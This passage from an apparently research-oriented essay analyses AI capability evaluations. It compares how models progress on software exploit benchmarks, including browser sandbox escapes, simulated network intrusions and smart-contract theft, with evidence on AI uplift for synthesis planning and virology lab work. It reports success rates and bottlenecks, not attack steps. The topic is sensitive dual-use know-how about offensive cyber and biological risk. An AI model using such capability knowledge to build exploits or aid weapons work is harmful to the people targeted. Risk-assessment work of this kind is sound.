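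Exploits must be exactly correct and are cheap to check, so progress in writing them could look steep because of pass-or-fail scoring and also be faster because of training. Synthesis routes must be exactly correct too, but laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of attempts. For persuasive text, developers can train on another model's predictions of what will persuade readers, but the model being trained may learn to take advantage of errors in those predictions. If reinforcement learning is a main cause of fast progress, exploit writing should therefore improve faster than synthesis planning, even though both require exactly correct outputs. The lack of partial credit makes the first successes harder to learn from, but cheap checking allows rapid improvement once they appear.

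## Evidence from working software exploits

If capabilities appear abruptly on tasks that require exactly correct outputs, exploit writing should show this most clearly, and in early 2026 it seemed to. Anthropic's best model at the time almost never wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser, but a model the company announced in April did so in most of its attempts.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security. Triggering one often causes a *crash*, in which the program stops because it has tried to do something forbidden, such as reading memory outside its own area. Attackers usually want more than a crash. Their usual goal is *arbitrary code execution*, which means making the target run whatever instructions they choose. Browsers have a *sandbox*, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of the program. An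 exploit that works only without the sandbox may be useless against the real browser.

### The Firefox 147 test

Anthropic and Mozilla first used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that it found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. However, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned these vulnerabilities into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive work, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

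Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the repeated experiment. Each model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and made five attempts from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to copy a secret to another directory, which was possible only with arbitrary code execution. An attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full code execution. The models attacked the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox and other surrounding defences, so even a full success would not have worked as an attack on someone using Firefox. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in version 148.

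The system card shows the results as charts. *Firefox 147*, an independent summary of the test, gives the percentages, including those from a second version of the test without the two most exploitable bugs.

| Model | At least partial control | Full code execution | At least partial control, two bugs removed | Full code execution, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
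| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |

The figures for Mythos Preview on the full test match those of Carlini and colleagues, who counted 181 full successes and 29 cases of partial control.

The small sample can't explain the jump. If attempts were independent, two successes in 250 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1% to 2.9%, and Mythos Preview's rate was more than twenty times the top of that range. Pass-or-fail scoring explains only part of the jump. With half marks for partial control, the average score rose about tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.78, while the rate of full success rose ninetyfold. But a score with only three levels is a crude graded score, and partial control is itself pass-or-fail.

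### One obstacle or many small mistakes

If many small, independent mistakes caused the failures, the compounding formula would give the average number of fatal mistakes per attempt as minus the natural logarithm of the success rate. The average would be 4.8 for Opus 4.6 and 0.32 for Mythos Preview, a 15-fold reduction.

A general improvement of that size should have been visible on other tests too. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Anthropic reports that the score with one attempt per task rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview. By the same formula, the average number of mistakes fell by roughly half, from 0.40 to 0.19. A 15-fold cut would have raised the score to 97%. Epoch AI suspects that unclear task descriptions keep the best achievable score well below 100%, so this comparison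 probably understates the improvement, but the measured cut is still far smaller than 15-fold.

Anthropic found that almost all of the successful attempts on Firefox used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different group of crashes. The 250 attempts were therefore closer to one or two tasks repeated many times than to 250 separate tasks. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, but the share of attempts that reached at least partial control stayed at about 85%.

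When Mythos Preview gained partial control, it went on to full code execution in 86% of attempts with the two bugs present and 5% without them. Opus 4.6 reached 5% with all the bugs available. So most of the failures came between gaining some control and running its own code. The compounding formula can reproduce the 4.4% if the remaining bugs take about ten times as many steps to exploit, but it doesn't explain why failures cluster at one point.

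A shared bottleneck explains the results better. Opus 4.6 could rarely turn partial control into code execution, even on the easiest bugs, while Mythos Preview could do so reliably on two of them. Since a model could choose those two bugs from any of the 50 starting points, nearly all the starting points were about equally hard (hurdles of the same height, in Barak's terms), and one improvement changed the outcome on nearly all of them.

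Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better after Anthropic removed the two bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that this smaller model also recognized them as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once those two were gone. If so, the full test understated what Sonnet 4.6 could do, because the model kept trying the two bugs it couldn't exploit.

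### Models that fall in between

A bottleneck can make many results change together even if the skill needed to pass it developed gradually. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview provide only two data points, but Anthropic has since run the same test on other models and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Announced (2026) | At least partial control | Full code execution | Share of partial control that became full |
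|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | July | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | April | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

The table lists the models in order of full success, and two of them now fall between 0.8% and 72.4%. Under the compounding formula, the average number of fatal mistakes drops from 4.8 to 2.4, 0.65, 0.32 and 0.12, with each figure between about a quarter and a half of the one before. The formula may be the wrong account of why attempts fail, but the two intermediate results show that part of the leap in April came from which models existed to be compared.

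Progress in the Opus line is consistent with a graded score giving earlier warning than a pass-or-fail score. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, partial control rose from 15% to 69% of attempts while full success was still below 10%. Full success then rose to 52% with Opus 5, eight weeks later. That rise is still fast, and the earlier full-exploit results alone would have given little reason to expect it.

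Once most attempts achieved partial success, the rate of partial success became a poor predictor of full success. Opus 5 gained at least partial control slightly more often than Mythos Preview but wrote far fewer full exploits. When a model scores near the maximum on the easier stage, its success rate on the harder stage can still be anywhere from low to high.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had published its fixes, so public discussion of the bugs might have helped it. Opus and Mythos are also separate product lines, and Anthropic does not publish how much compute it used to train each model. Outsiders therefore cannot plot exploit skill against training compute, which they would need to do to test how steeply skill rises with scale.

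### Where attempts stop on a ladder

Lee and Brumley used a finer-grained score for Chrome. They tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and recorded how many of the 16 rungs each model climbed. They gave the models a description of each bug and its fix, so the task was to exploit the flaw, not find it. Unlike the Firefox test, this one left V8's sandbox and other usual defences on. Each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The table counts a bug in a tier if any of the three attempts reached at least one of that tier's rungs.

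| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Broader control outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
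| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley open their paper with the sentence "Exploitation is not a binary event." The table supports this, since the models differ widely in how far they get. But some tiers are much harder to reach than others. Dividing each tier's count by the previous tier's count gives the odds of advancing, though only roughly, because a model can sometimes reach a higher tier without reaching every lower one.

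| Step | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the flaw | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| From triggering the flaw to limited control | 50% | 48% | 95% |
| From limited control to escaping the sandbox | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| From escaping the sandbox to full code execution | no cases | 0% of 2 bugs | 86% |

Mythos Preview had limited control on 35 bugs and escaped the sandbox on 21 of them. That makes 60% a fairer estimate of its chance of escaping than Lee and Brumley's figure of close to 1, which covers only the 21 bugs on which it escaped.

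The sandbox is the hardest step for the other models. Together, the eight publicly available models gained limited control in 54 combinations of model and bug and escaped it in two. Exploits for all 41 bugs must get past the same sandbox, so a model that learns to escape it can suddenly complete many of them. Mythos Preview's 18 successes also came from several kinds of bug, while the weaker models made most of their progress on one kind.

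If Opus 4.7 had matched Mythos Preview's odds at the sandbox and the final step but kept its own odds on the earlier steps, it would have completed exploits for about six bugs instead of none. Those last two steps would therefore account for the abrupt change from no exploits to some, but much of Mythos Preview's lead, the difference between six and eighteen, would come from greater skill at the earlier steps.

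Even where capability appears to jump sharply, the weaker models had low but nonzero success rates. Opus 4.7 escaped the sandbox on one bug when the testing software prompted it to keep going. GPT-5.5 escaped on two without such prompts, and it achieved full code execution on one bug when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. A scale with more intermediate steps around the sandbox escape might have shown the weaker models getting closer to it, although someone would first have to define those steps.

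Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the other models succeed, because failed attempts often ended well before the limit of 300 turns. But some models may just give up early. Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt on average, against $30 for Opus 4.7, so an attacker could make almost seven attempts with the cheaper model for the same money. The extra attempts would help only if the cheaper model had some chance of exploiting the bug.

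*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the sandbox a capability cliff. They report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, counting the attempts with extra prompts.

The same gap later closed in the Opus line. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with five attempts per bug, Opus 4.8 completed two exploits, Opus 5 completed 99 and Mythos 5 completed 132. With prompts to keep trying, the graded score, which is the average number of rungs reached, was 5.6 for Opus 4.8, 10.1 for Opus 5 and 10.8 for Mythos 5. Both scores jumped in the two months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the pass-or-fail score greatly exaggerated the change, since completed exploits rose about fiftyfold while the graded score nearly doubled.

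Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Carlini and colleagues also attribute Mythos Preview's exploit skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So neither jump seems to have come from targeted practice with an exploit checker. Training on ordinary code that software can check might have contributed, but Anthropic has not published enough about its training for outsiders to tell.

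### More targets, smaller jumps

Two bugs dominated the Firefox test, and a single defence dominated ExploitBench. If much of the abruptness arose because many tasks shared the same obstacles, tests with more varied targets should show smaller jumps.

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities in the V8 engine, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours per task and the main defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended vulnerability in 15 tasks and Mythos Preview did so in 157. Including tasks where the model got in through a different flaw, the totals were 36 and 226. Successes through the intended vulnerability therefore rose about tenfold, compared with ninetyfold on Firefox, even though ExploitGym gives no partial credit.

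Mythos Preview still failed most of the tasks, though some were impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow code execution. If the share is 65%, Opus 4.6 solved 2.6% of the possible tasks and Mythos Preview solved 27%. Mythos Preview seems to have become able to solve a large group of tasks, but many harder ones remain beyond its ability.

Anthropic also tests whether a model can both find a flaw and exploit it, using software from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continually checks open-source programs for bugs. Anthropic grades the worst result on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of about 7,000 places in the software. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, one in the third and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595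 crashes in the two lowest tiers and took complete control of ten targets.

The increase from zero successes to ten may not reflect a new ability. Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a rate of 0.14%, and zero successes rules out only rates above about 0.04%. Opus 4.6 might have been only three or four times less likely to succeed, or a thousand times less likely, and this test can't distinguish between the two. The test's lower tiers give more information, and there the improvement was a little over twofold.

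SCONE-bench scores models by how much money they steal in simulated attacks on *smart contracts*, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer funds according to fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues used a version with 12 contracts that real attackers exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, and was the only model to exploit all 12.

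On this measure, Mythos Preview hardly stands out from the trend. The best total doubled every 1.1 months until Claude Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. At the faster pace, a 75% lead equals about 17 days of progress. But the trend is very steep, and with only twelve contracts, one valuable target can shift the total a lot. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to its being the only model that could exploit every contract.

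### Long attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a company involves more than writing one exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack through a long chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts.

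Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed three of ten, while average progress rose by a little over a third, from 16 steps to 22. The compounding formula fits these results fairly well. If every step has the same chance of ending the attempt, the averages imply a failure rate per step of 4.7% for Opus 4.6 and 2.4% for Mythos Preview. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview 46%. With so few attempts, both observed results are compatible with those figures.

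Halving the error rate is therefore enough to explain this result, whereas the Firefox result would need a fifteenfold cut. The calculation is idealized, because the steps differ in difficulty and some attempts ended at their limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. But on this range, a new capability seems to have appeared mainly because a gradual improvement became visible when the model completed a long chain of steps.

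The ranges are also easier than most real networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining a foothold.

Newer results, reproduced in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, show that a pass-or-fail score can hide how far a model got. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. No model has finished Doing Life, a similar AISI range with some basic defences. In their best attempts, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 each reached step 21 of 23, and Opus 5 reached step 22. All three score zero for completion, as would a model that failed at the first step.

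Results on a third range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, haven't improved steadily. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and couldn't finish. AISI later recorded three completions in ten attempts by Mythos Preview, but none by the newer Mythos 5 or Opus 5. A generally stronger model can still fail when completion depends on getting past one particular point.

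### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

Single tests can exaggerate or hide a jump, so Epoch AI's combined index is useful. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, and the size of Mythos Preview's jump is quite uncertain.

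The index has to connect old tests with new ones. Mythos Preview solved every problem that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, so Cybench can't measure how much better it is than a model that solves nearly all of them. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared only in May 2026, so the trend and the measured departure from it rest partly on different tests. Most of these tests also measure exploit writing, which is often scored pass or fail.

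Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. They were partly right about the scores. Epoch AI explains that some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy of Mythos Preview saved during its development, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. But the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so they could show little difference between the two.

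The jump looks less abrupt from inside the company than from outside. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was roughly at the level of GPT-5.5, which was much closer to trend. People with access to that checkpoint could have measured the improvement from it to the final version, which was the only one the public saw.

The sceptics have a better case on finding vulnerabilities. A Mythos Preview search of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples.

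The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that this increase proves a leap in ability, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is less clear. Opus 5's results on a later version of the OSS-Fuzz test fit this distinction. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 earned some credit on similar shares of starting points (79% and 80%), but Opus 5 took complete control of only four targets, compared with thirteen for Mythos 5.

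This contrast supports the hypothesis to some extent, since finding a flaw tolerates more error than exploiting it. A vague or partly wrong report can still lead an expert to a real bug. But bug finding can have a sudden effect too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how AI-written bug reports went from "unwanted slop" to very good within a few months. Maintainers lose time on wrong reports, so the reports become worth reading only when enough of them are right. Epoch AI adds that Mythos Preview can often write an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Its skill at writing exploits therefore also helps it check the flaws it finds.

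### Open-weight models

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. By October, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could write exploits against complete versions of Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports tests of GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model produced a working exploit for each of the six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 per release.

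This was a harder target than the one in Anthropic's Firefox test, because the browser's defences were switched on. Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.1 gained limited control on only 3 of the 41 bugs in ExploitBench and never escaped the sandbox, but its result is hard to compare with GLM 5.3's. The researchers let GLM 5.3 work for up to 48 hours on each release, and they had spent more than $100,000 on building the test environment and on preliminary trials. An attacker starting from nothing would have to repeat at least some of that work.

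The six successes were not independent either, because those against the most recent releases all depended on the same additional flaw. Mozilla did not know about this flaw until the researchers reported it, and fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind more difficult. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, none of which succeeded.

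## Evidence from synthesis routes and laboratory work

Chemists and biologists also work through long chains of steps, and a half-finished product may be of little use. If exactness alone made capabilities abrupt, AI should become useful for laboratory work as suddenly as it seemed to for exploits. However, some kinds of error that would make an exploit fail do not ruin laboratory work, and people in the laboratory wait much longer to find out whether they have succeeded.

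### Yields, minimum amounts and slow answers

The *yield* of a chemical step is the amount of product it gives, as a share of the most it could give. Suppose a chemist makes a dye in ten steps, each with a yield of 80%. The final amount is 0.8^10, or about 11% of what perfect steps would give. A program with ten parts, each with an 80% chance of being right, would work about 11% of the time and otherwise produce nothing of use. The chemist gets some dye every time, and could make the full amount by starting with about nine times as much material. The final amount also improves gradually, rising to 20% if the yield of each step rises to 85%.

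This tolerance has limits. If one of the ten steps gives no product at all, the final amount is zero, however well the others go. If a user needs a minimum amount or purity, the result either passes or fails, even though amount and purity vary gradually. Some results must also be exact, such as a DNA sequence, where one wrong letter can ruin the function. A laboratory project usually includes both steps that tolerate error and steps that must be exact.

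Chemists can often reach the same product by several routes, so one impossible step doesn't have to end the project. But trying another route takes days or weeks, uses up materials, and may produce results that are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because everyday laboratory evidence includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An attacker who tests an exploit on a copy of the target can usually tell whether it worked.

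### How benchmarks score a synthesis route

*Retrosynthesis* means planning a synthesis backwards, from the product to the starting materials. Most benchmarks test a single step, in which the model receives a product and proposes sets of materials that might react to form it. Under *exact match*, a proposal counts as correct only if it is the set recorded in the dataset, though other sets may work just as well. *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019) objected that this scoring rewards a model more for retrieving expected answers than for predicting chemistry.

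Exact-match scoring can hide a capability. Suppose a route has five steps, the model makes one proposal for each, and half of the proposals that would work happen to match the recorded answer.

| Share of proposals that would work | Chance that all five steps would work | Chance that all five match the record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 3.1% |

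The model in the last row plans every route correctly but scores 3.1% under exact match. Its score could still jump if it learned which of several valid answers the chemists in the dataset tended to use, but that would not make it better at planning how to make the product.

The usual alternative is a *round-trip* test. A second model predicts what the proposed materials would produce, and the proposal passes if the prediction matches the intended product. *RetroDiff* (2023) reports results for several systems, including GLN, whose first proposals passed 82.5% of the time. When GLN made five proposals per product, at least one passed for 94.0% of products, but only 66.2% of all the proposals passed. The 94.0% figure, called *coverage*, is a form of pass@k with software as the checker. It overstates how useful a model is to someone who can try only one proposal in the laboratory. *Re-evaluating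 Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) found that researchers used the name "round-trip accuracy" for both kinds of figure, and *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) still warns that researchers run the test in different ways, which can make studies impossible to compare.

The second model also makes mistakes. *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction* (2024) applied a round-trip score to 638 feasible routes and 389 infeasible ones. The score passed 94% of the feasible routes, but also 48% of the infeasible ones. With that mix, about three-quarters of the routes that passed were feasible. If a weaker planner produced feasible routes only 10% of the time, the same error rates would mean that just 18% of its passing routes were feasible. A round-trip test can therefore make a capability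 seem to arrive earlier than it does, while exact match can make it seem to arrive later. Neither test measures how steeply success would rise in a real laboratory.

### Knowledge tests

Tests of laboratory knowledge are faster than experiments because they ask models questions whose answers experts already know. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

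Top scores on this test have since risen slowly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts and roughly 58% for GPT-6 Astra. The new model also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on the pathogen test.

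When AI passed the experts depends on the test. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compared several OpenAI models on two sets of troubleshooting questions. Every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions, but none reached the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors planted in published protocols. OpenAI had adapted the second set from a multiple-choice test to require written answers, and considers this version harder and more realistic.

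Access to AI also makes novices much better at such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. They beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although they often did worse than the AI alone. If laboratory work depended mainly on knowing the answers, novices with AI should have been far more successful in the laboratory too.

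### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for hazardous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

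The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were too few successes to show much about AI's effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Two more successes with AI would have put that group ahead. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on this outcome, but that the results as a whole showed a positive trend.

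On one task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

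They then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, much as Lee and Brumley had done for exploits. On 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the other group. The exception was the last step of a DNA assembly task, which required two products with exactly the right sequence, apart from a few permitted variants. The cell-growing task accepted any result above a minimum level of health. So AI helped most clearly on a task that accepted a range of results and gave no visible advantage at the end of one that required an exact result, as the hypothesis would suggest. But this compares only two tasks, and the models also gave much worse advice about the DNA task.

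Another pass mark shows how arbitrary the line between success and failure can be. Participants passed the last core task if they made enough of the product. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers lowered the required amount to a fifth of the original because the first target did not suit the materials they had supplied. A sample that fell between the two amounts would therefore pass only under the lower target.

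Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect. On average, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the workflow. Participants with AI came to think it less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

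Trials of this kind are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the companies had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

### A wrong choice before the experiment began

Many people took the trial as evidence that the main barrier was *tacit knowledge*, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another barrier, which they and a colleague found by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

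Before starting the DNA task in the laboratory, participants had to make a choice that required only desk analysis. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 had made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The models often gave wrong advice about the choice, but 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

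If a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The wrong choice made success impossible for anyone who made it, but since others had chosen correctly, correcting the error would only have about doubled the group's success rate. That is far less than the ninetyfold rise in Anthropic's Firefox test.

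People who ask the same model the same question tend to get the same wrong answer. A model upgrade can correct that error for many of them at once, even if each user's manual skill improves slowly.

### Gradual growth or a missing piece

On one reading of this evidence, biological and chemical risk will grow gradually. Many steps tolerate imperfect work, a bad yield still leaves some product, and slow experiments limit how quickly people can learn from their failures. The knowledge scores, the trial's step-by-step results and recent comparisons between models all fit this reading. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across its biological tests and still had several of the weaknesses that made Mythos 5.1 a poor substitute for scarce experts. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters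 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expect the risk to grow more slowly than novices' success. They associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

A competing explanation is that one missing piece of know-how can block all progress until someone supplies it. In ExploitBench, the missing piece was how to escape the sandbox. The DNA task had a similar but partial bottleneck, and a better model could probably have removed much of it.

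Steady improvement could also lead to a fairly sudden rise in success, even if no single missing piece is holding it back. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had participants write virology protocols with a model's help. Protocols written with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. None was complete. If critical failures occurred independently, the compounding formula would predict that about 0.14% of protocols would be flawless at the older average and 1.4% at the newer one. A small trial would probably contain no flawless protocols at either rate. If the average fell to 1, the rate would be 37%. But critical failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, and an experienced person might notice and correct some of them in the laboratory, which would make the rise more gradual.

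Researchers disagree about how much a lack of manual skill slows people down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats skill in carrying out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives each side some support. More than half of the participants in each group, with and without AI, completed the cell-growing task within eight weeks, which surprised the researchers. But very few in either group completed the whole workflow.

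The trial cannot show what 2026 models would do, and the newer evidence rests mostly on expert judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In an independent review, MCNAIR notes that the evaluations behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. With so few attempts, the evaluations could easily miss a low success rate.

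OpenAI has begun to test longer stretches of work in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model plans several weeks of harmless experiments, operates simulated instruments and recovers from mistakes. The test scores how much of the workflow the model can carry out alone, so it could reveal progress long before a model can complete the whole workflow. OpenAI has not yet decided what score should cause concern. A simulation is much cheaper to run than a laboratory, but it may leave out the practical difficulties that caused the novices to fail.

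Some biological work needs no laboratory. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can recreate specialized models whose developers have withheld some details, in some cases to prevent misuse. An agent can run its code and compare the results with published ones, so progress on this kind of task may resemble progress in programming more than progress in laboratory work.

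Automation could also make laboratory work more like programming. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. Someone using such a laboratory needs less manual skill, and if experiments became cheap enough, agents could make and check many more attempts. That would weaken two of the main reasons for expecting gradual progress. However, people still had to build AutoDNA, prepare its materials and deal with some of its equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

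## Exactly graded and leniently graded tasks compared

The exploit results show steep progress on an exactly graded task, but the hypothesis also predicts that the same AI systems improved less abruptly on leniently graded tasks. If performance on medical advice and persuasion had jumped just as much between the same models, the need for exactly correct outputs could not explain the jump in exploit performance.

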